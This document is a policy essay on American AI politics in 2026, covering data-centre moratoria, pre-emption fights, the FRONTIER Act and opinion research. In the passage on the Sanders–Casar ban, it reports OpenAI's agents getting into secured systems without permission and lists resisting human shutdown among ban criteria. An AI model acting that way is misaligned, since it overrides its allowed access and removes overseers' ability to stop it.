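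### Refusal in one town at a time

Refusing a project locally requires the fewest people to agree. In Texas, Denton's council voted unanimously to pause new data centres for 90 days while it rewrites its rules. Fort Worth residents returned about 1,500 surveys, which helped set the questions for a city commission that made 19 recommendations on cooling, zoning and noise. In Prosper, a developer withdrew its proposal hours before the council was due to discuss it, so opponents won without a vote. CBS News reported all three cases in *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

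Denton's stated reasons were utility costs, the environment and the reliability of the power grid, not fear of losing control of AI.

### Institutions that speak for the public

The AI industry's clearest defeat in Congress came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. Few voters were paying attention to the ban, which was one clause in a large budget bill, but governors and attorneys general of both parties had lobbied against it, as had some faith leaders.

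It is hard to say how much any one group contributed. Congress also left a similar measure out of that year's defence bill after faith leaders objected, but state officials, who had an obvious interest in keeping their own powers, objected too.

### Low priority and organised money

Legislators risk few votes by ignoring AI, since between 1 and 6% of voters name it as a leading issue. But voters may want a crackdown on AI companies even if they don't vote on it. Mills reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose survey produced the 1% figure, found that voters listed AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug makers.

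Congressional committee leaders can much more easily put their own power ahead of AI policy when voters give the issue low priority. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction.

Companies, by contrast, rank AI policy very high. Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

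Well-funded opposition does not always succeed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the same association asked him to veto it. Opponents had more success in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge had ruled.

Companies are one organised interest among several. In Illinois, a bill to make data centres report their water and energy use failed in the spring and stalled again in the autumn, amid disputes between the industry, environmental groups and trade unions. The bill's House sponsor said "everything" was left to settle, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026).

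### The fight over state laws

Pre-emption is an obstacle because states have been far more active than Congress. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by the trade association's count. Since Congress refused to block them, the White House has tried other means, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out:

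- *11 December 2025:* Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- *20 March 2026:* The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- *1 July 2026:* The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

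The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws without Congress. No court has settled the question. Judging by Colorado's experience, a lawsuit can change a state's law anyway.

In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June that would have blocked certain state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models and would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that state laws could exceed.

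Suppose federal law required an audit every two years and New York required one every year. If the federal rule were a ceiling, it would override New York's. If it were a floor, New York would keep its annual audit, and states with no rule would get the federal one. Laws that differ in kind are harder to compare. If a state required one very thorough audit every three years, someone would have to decide whether that protects people more than a lighter one every two years.

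Trahan's change came 16 days after the election, but it is weak evidence that she was responding to worry about AI. Democrats will control the House in January, so she has less need of Republican votes there. She will still need them to end a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 senators, or to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. By December the Democrats had at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Keith reported on a 1 December panel at which neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor the privacy centre's director expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

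### Laws that came before the alarm

States passed the main American laws on the most advanced AI before the alarm of September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024, set up an expert panel, and signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which increases transparency and accountability for the largest models, in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

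General unease may have made these votes politically safe, but they seem to owe more to a few determined legislators, expert advisers and states copying one another. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill on advanced models that few residents had probably heard of, but stalled on data centres, which many residents were angry about. One state isn't enough to establish a general pattern, but a law that affects a handful of companies offends fewer organised interests than one that affects electricity, water and construction jobs.

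The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September followed the alarm much more closely. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee the arrangement. He had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, and the midterm elections were five weeks away, so he may have been anticipating voters' reaction. But chief executives had also been asking for outside evaluators, and Trump had good reason to prefer a promise to regulation, which he opposed. The accord has no legal force, whereas 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll published the day after the signing supported *requiring* companies to meet independent standards.

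### Does policy usually follow opinion?

Political scientists have studied this for decades, mostly on older issues. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared Americans' views on spending with what Congress actually approved for defence and five social programmes. In his model, the demand for more policy is the gap between what people want and what they have:

R = P* − P,

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the demand for more. When spending rose, people asked for less of an increase, much as a thermostat stops calling for heat once a room is warm.

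Suppose the public wants AI rules with a strictness of 7 on a ten-point scale, and the current rules are at 2. The demand for stricter rules is the difference, 5. If Congress passed an audit law that raised strictness to 5, that demand would fall to 2, even though nobody had changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. A pollster who asked only whether government should do *more* might mistake the drop for a backlash.

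The thermostat model may not fit AI yet. Wlezien expected it to work where policy is clear and matters to the public, and most people couldn't say what the RAISE Act requires. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, also limit the model to issues that divide the parties. They argue that opinion on some other issues follows slow changes in society's values. If AI is one of those issues, passing a law might do little to reduce public demand for more laws.

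*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein 2003) reviewed published studies and concluded that opinion has a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one on issues people care about most. That pattern seems to work against people who want AI regulated. A later review, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), covered articles in 68 journals from 2000 to 2020 and found that most often neither opinion nor advocacy influenced policy. It had not been peer reviewed, and it includes the caveat that better measurement might reveal larger effects. Neither review supports the assumption that an 86% majority will in time get the policy it wants.

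In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared almost 1,800 proposed policies with the preferences of average and affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups. They found that affluent people and business groups had a substantial independent effect on what government did, while average citizens had almost no independent effect.

Bashir (2015) used a simulation to argue that Gilens and Page's method underestimates the influence of average citizens. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, raises another objection. According to the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on political spending, the paper found that the rich and the middle class agree on about 90% of policies, and that the rich win 53% of the disagreements. Out of 100 proposals, the two groups would disagree on about ten, and each would win roughly five.

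Rich people and everyone else may not differ much on AI either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulatory plans and asked which they preferred. The plans varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Well-educated, well-paid professionals favoured safety less strongly than other people, but more strongly favoured putting governments in charge. So Gilens and Page's finding about business groups seems the more relevant one here.

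Overall, respondents chose plans that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first, or roughly 56% to 44%. Some pairs may have contained two plans with the same aim, which would hide part of the preference. Polls that ask people to choose between care and speed find a much wider split, with 8 in 10 choosing care. Lundgren and Tallberg still conclude that American policy is out of step with American opinion, though their experiment did not test whether people would vote based on these preferences.

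### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The role of public fear in halting American reactor orders is easy to overstate. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, support for building more reactors fell, recovered somewhat and then declined through the 1980s. Utilities ordered no new reactors for decades, but this sequence alone does not show that frightened voters stopped them.

Reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 in 1973 and two in 1978, and they finished none of those they ordered between 1975 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had planned for, interest rates were high and construction was running far over budget.

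Fear mattered more for plants already under construction. The federal regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then demanded many changes, including workable plans to evacuate the surrounding area. The evacuation requirement gave local governments a new power. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant. The governor supported the county, and the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, closed without entering commercial service. But in 1980, a year after the accident, voters in Maine chose to keep their reactor running.

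Nuclear power also had a fight over federal pre-emption. Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic. By analogy, a town that pauses data centres because of electricity bills may be on firmer legal ground than one that cites fear of superintelligence. Lawyers may choose the justifications most likely to survive in court, which is another reason to be careful about inferring motives from the text of an ordinance.

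AI differs from nuclear power in two ways that weaken the comparison. The nuclear industry was already cutting back when it faced public fear in the 1970s, but demand for computing was growing fast in 2026, so public fear would have to stop companies that want to build. Companies can also train AI models far from the people who use them, while a reactor has to be fairly near its customers.

After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up a private body to inspect one another's plants, an arrangement that resembles the White House accord. But those inspections were backed by a federal regulator that could shut a plant down.

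### One mood, several remedies

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. The result doesn't show which guardrails they had in mind. In New Mexico the word refers to rules on energy, water and local jobs, and Lara Cadena rejects guardrails altogether. "Voters did not ask us for guardrails," she said. "Voters don't want data centers."

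| Measure | What it does or would do | Independent safety standards for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Local data-centre ban | Keeps large sites out of one town | No |
| Senate's affordability bill | Changes federal permitting and protects households from energy costs | No |
| Proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Makes companies able to shut their systems down | No, only a shutdown capability |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits, incident reports and safety assessments for the largest models | Yes |
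| White House accord | Commits six companies to outside auditors | Partly, and only by promise |

A voter could consistently support every measure in the table, but none can replace another. Banning data centres in every Ohio town would not lead to the inspection of any AI models. If the FRONTIER Act passed, a family near a data centre could still face higher electricity bills. Two California bills from the 2025–26 session, SB 813 and AB 1405, address who should check AI systems and who should check the auditors, but they would not help that family either.

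Some remedies conflict with each other. A national ban on data centres would prevent local choice, and a federal ceiling would prevent stricter state rules. Politicians on both sides of each dispute can cite the same 91% figure.

Vague ideas of control also cause problems within a single bill. Crowell & Moring's summary of the superintelligence ban from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar lists criteria that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents got into secured systems without permission in July. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban might already cover existing systems. If a system had to meet all of them, companies could build a very dangerous one that fell just outside the ban.

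The FRONTIER Act is more precise about who may restrict an AI model. According to a July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The bill therefore addresses two fears, by giving the government a way to stop a runaway system and by making it harder for a president to use such powers to punish a company he dislikes.

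### Fear as a reason for law

Opponents of quick regulation say that fear leads to bad laws. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that frightened people focus on the worst outcome and neglect how unlikely it is, and that they overlook the dangers of precautions themselves, such as the harm from delaying a drug. The Cato Institute warns that pressure to "do something" about children and chatbots could produce laws that damage privacy and free expression.

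The opposing argument is that people are entitled to a say in risks that others impose on them, even if they misjudge the odds. Paul Slovic showed that laypeople care about consent and fairness as well as death tolls, and he did not regard this as a mistake. A woman may reasonably accept a risk from her own car that she would refuse from a factory next door. Companies strengthen this argument when they keep projects secret until shortly before a vote, as happened in Harwood.

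Some of these fears are also less speculative than others. CBS News describes a study by Cornell University researchers of four large power grids between 2020 and 2025, which found that the energy costs of data centres fell hardest on poorer, rural households. Someone in such a household who votes for a pause is reacting to a real cost, not panicking. The objection about fear is stronger against a law on superintelligence, because nobody has yet seen the harm it is meant to prevent.

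"Fear makes bad law" is a better argument about how to write a law than about whether to have one. If Denton's 90-day pause turns out to be a mistake, the town has lost three months. An emergency order that the government must defend at a hearing is similarly easy to correct. A permanent ban with prison sentences is harder to correct, so its supporters need better evidence. Delay can also do harm, because rules written after a catastrophe come too late for its victims, and if nobody can regain control of a system, there may be no later chance to write them.

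The argument from consent works best for data centres because the people who bear most of the local burden can vote on them. Cato opposes national bans but agrees that communities should decide, even if they say no. A machine that escaped human control would put everyone at risk, and no town, state or country could consent for everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in five of their seven countries preferred international rules for AI to national ones. The exceptions were the two countries whose agreement would matter most. People in the United States had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules.
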